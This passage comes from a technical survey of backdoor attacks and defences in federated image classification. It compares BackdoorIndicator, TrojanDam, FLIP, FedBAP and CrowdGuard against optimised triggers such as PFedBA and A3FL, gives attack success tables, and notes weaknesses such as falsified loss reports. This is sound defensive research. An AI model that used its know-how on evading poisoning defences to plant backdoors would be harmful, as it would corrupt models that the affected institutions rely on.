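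BackdoorIndicator also failed against PFedBA, which optimises its trigger so that the triggered gradient matches the honest one. PFedBA reached 96.6% attack success. An update that closely resembles honest training may erase the planted task, as honest training does. BackdoorIndicator did much better against A3FL in BackFed, so its value depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the trigger.

### Occupying the model's spare capacity

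TrojanDam, the defence that Dai and colleagues propose instead, interferes with backdoors without trying to identify malicious clients. Backdoors tend to settle in weights that honest training hardly changes. Before each round, the server trains the global model on out-of-distribution images with fresh random noise and random labels. It mixes in other unrelated images, labelled by the current model, as a substitute for the clients' data. This training changes only about 15% of the weights, those that respond most to the random labels and least to the substitute task. Honest clients then start from a model in which these weights are active, so their updates interfere with a backdoor stored there.

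Dai and colleagues tested two optimised triggers on CIFAR-10, with one malicious client among the ten selected in every round. The table gives the ASR over the last 20 of 100 rounds and the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Defence | CerP, ASR | CerP, accuracy | PFedBA, ASR | PFedBA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 79.1 | 90.2 | 97.5 | 87.2 |
| DeepSight | 45.8 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 88.8 |
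| FLAME | 91.0 | 88.4 | 99.0 | 87.8 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 41.7 | 89.4 | 96.6 | 86.7 |
| TrojanDam | 30.8 | 87.3 | 36.0 | 86.6 |

PFedBA reached about 80% within ten rounds under every other defence. Ten poisoned updates are few, so the trigger probably worked fairly well on the model from the start. If so, TrojanDam may have made the model less sensitive to such patterns as well as harder to poison. A run without poisoned updates would show how much of the remaining 36.0% the trigger achieves without poisoning.

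TrojanDam is still much weaker against optimised triggers than against fixed ones. With the same number of random-label images, it kept a fixed trigger's ASR below 35% for more than 1,600 rounds, but PFedBA's ASR passed that level within 100. The test stopped there, so PFedBA's ASR could have risen further.

The method lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 90.2% to 86.7% with training on 800 random-label images per round. With 200 images, accuracy was 89.0%, but the backdoor became effective much sooner. The method also depends on suitable data. These images came from CIFAR-100, whose small photographs closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. When Dai and colleagues used handwritten characters or pure noise instead, the ASR of a fixed trigger rose from about 23% to between 56% and 72%. A hospital that trains on scans may struggle to find unrelated images that resemble its own as closely.

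### Honest clients that search for the trigger

Honest clients can also train the model to resist triggers. In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), each honest client searches the global model for small patterns that turn images of one class into another. It adds these patterns to its own images, keeps the correct labels and trains on them. The server averages the updates as usual. This training lowers the model's confidence on triggered images, so the finished model is set to give no classification when its confidence is low.

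FLIP proves that if the patterns honest clients find are close enough to the attacker's trigger, the clients' training must raise the loss on triggered inputs and lower the ASR, while changing the loss on clean inputs only slightly. The proof covers a model with a single layer of weights, and a defender cannot check the condition without knowing the trigger. In experiments with fixed patches and attackers in every round, FLIP reduced the ASR to about 15%, while most competing defences left it at 100%.

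An optimised trigger defeated the defence. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested A3FL with 10 of 100 clients malicious. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, with the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 20 rounds and the clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100 | 86.2 | 100 | 58.4 |
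| Krum | 10.4 | 45.1 | 1.3 | 26.6 |
| FLAME | 100 | 79.5 | 1.3 | 48.2 |
| FLIP | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 58.2 |
| FedBAP | 2.4 | 89.3 | 2.6 | 63.1 |

FLIP barely reduced accuracy, but it did nothing to stop A3FL. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, however, it held a fixed patch to a 4.4% attack success rate. A3FL probably withstood FLIP because it simulates this kind of training on its own copy of the model and prepares its trigger accordingly. If Yan and colleagues used A3FL's official code, the code's error with impossible pixel values may also have made the attack too strong.

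FedBAP, their own defence, is the most successful of these methods against an optimised trigger. At a chosen round, clients search for the smallest image region that can change the model's prediction, and the server combines these regions into one shared region. Each client then fills the shared region with a pattern that changes the network's internal features as much as possible, and trains on the altered images with correct labels. Whenever the model adapts to the patterns, the server has the clients train against them more strongly.

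A3FL's attack success rate of 2.4% against FedBAP is far below what a good trigger often achieves even on an unpoisoned model. Because A3FL keeps searching for a better trigger on the current model, this suggests that FedBAP made the model less sensitive to such patterns, which no filter can do. However, the result covers only one attack, which uses a small patch.

The higher accuracy probably comes from the extra training that FedBAP's clients do in every round. This is a simpler explanation than the one Yan and colleagues give, that resisting the patterns helps the model learn robust features. In a test with a fixed trigger, a version without the adaptive strength or the computed pattern failed to stop the backdoor, with an ASR of 97.9%, but raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The full version reached 90.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on stopping the backdoor.

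In the same test, FedBAP's protection came mostly from its adaptive strength. Removing that raised the ASR from 1.6% to 97.3%, while replacing the computed pattern with random values raised it only to 2.3%. The right setting for the strength depends on the attack, and an operator does not know which attack to expect. With 40% of clients malicious and A3FL as the attack, Yan and colleagues found that the backdoor returned when the step size was below 3 and that accuracy suffered at 4. They used a step size of 1 against the fixed trigger.

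FedBAP also computes the shared region only once. DPOT chooses new pixel positions in every round and IBA changes the whole image, so either attack could avoid a defence that trains one region. Yan and colleagues did not test FedBAP against either attack.

### Clients that inspect one another's models

In CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues, clients check each other's models on their own data. Each checking client compares how neurons in the models' hidden layers respond and looks for models whose behaviour has changed unusually. The server then groups the clients' verdicts so that a dishonest minority cannot decide the outcome. This gives the server evidence from many datasets, which helps when honest clients' data have little in common.

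Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and accepted every benign one in many settings, including some with very uneven data. Removing only poisoned models leaves the accuracy unchanged. They also argue that an attacker cannot hide a backdoor in all hidden layers without weakening it. This is plausible for a fixed trigger, which the network has to learn. But an optimised trigger may need hardly any change to the network, and the clients that check the models have only clean images, so they may have little to detect.

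CrowdGuard assumes that most clients are honest and that every client has trusted hardware. Rieger and colleagues designed it mainly for small groups of institutions. Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average. At that speed, a phone in a round with 1,000 clients would have to download 1,000 models and then spend about 25 minutes checking them.

### Where clean data would come from

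Federated learning exists because the server does not have the clients' data, so a defence that needs clean examples works against the purpose of federated learning. Hu and colleagues raise this objection against FLTrust, and it applies equally to fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a trusted client could fine-tune the model on its own data, or that the server could use public data or examples from volunteers. They note that the set of clean examples must stay small, because a server with plenty of data could train a model without the clients.

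Each source has a drawback. A single trusted client may hold few examples of what other clients need, so fine-tuning on its data could erase what the model learned from those clients. The volunteers could include an attacker. Public data may differ from private data in ways that lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests, using more than 2,000 images brought almost no further benefit, but nobody has established how many a system with thousands of varied clients would need.

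BackdoorIndicator and TrojanDam avoid the privacy problem by using unrelated images, while FLIP and FedBAP avoid it by leaving the work to clients. The extra computing time for clients is a greater burden on phones than on hospitals.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation rules out most filters. The table shows what each defence needs to receive.

| Defence | What the server needs | Possible with secure aggregation? |
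|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics | Every update | No |
| Fine-tuning with norm clipping | The sum, and proof that each update is short enough | Yes |
| AlignIns | Every update | No |
| BackdoorIndicator | Every client's model | No |
| TrojanDam | The sum of clipped updates | Only with a protocol that enforces the clipping |
| FLIP | The sum | Yes |
| FedBAP | Sums of updates, image regions and loss values | Yes |
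| CrowdGuard | Every model, inside protected hardware | Hardware takes the place of the protocol |

Clipping works with secure aggregation because a client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. But 4 malicious clients out of 20 defeated the combination of clipping and fine-tuning, and the three combinations that Fenaux and colleagues could not break all require the server to have access to every individual update.

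FedBAP fits secure aggregation better, but hiding the clients' reports creates a new weakness. The server uses the average loss that clients report to set the strength of the training. One client can shift this average by reporting a false value, and the server cannot tell which client did so because it sees only the sum.
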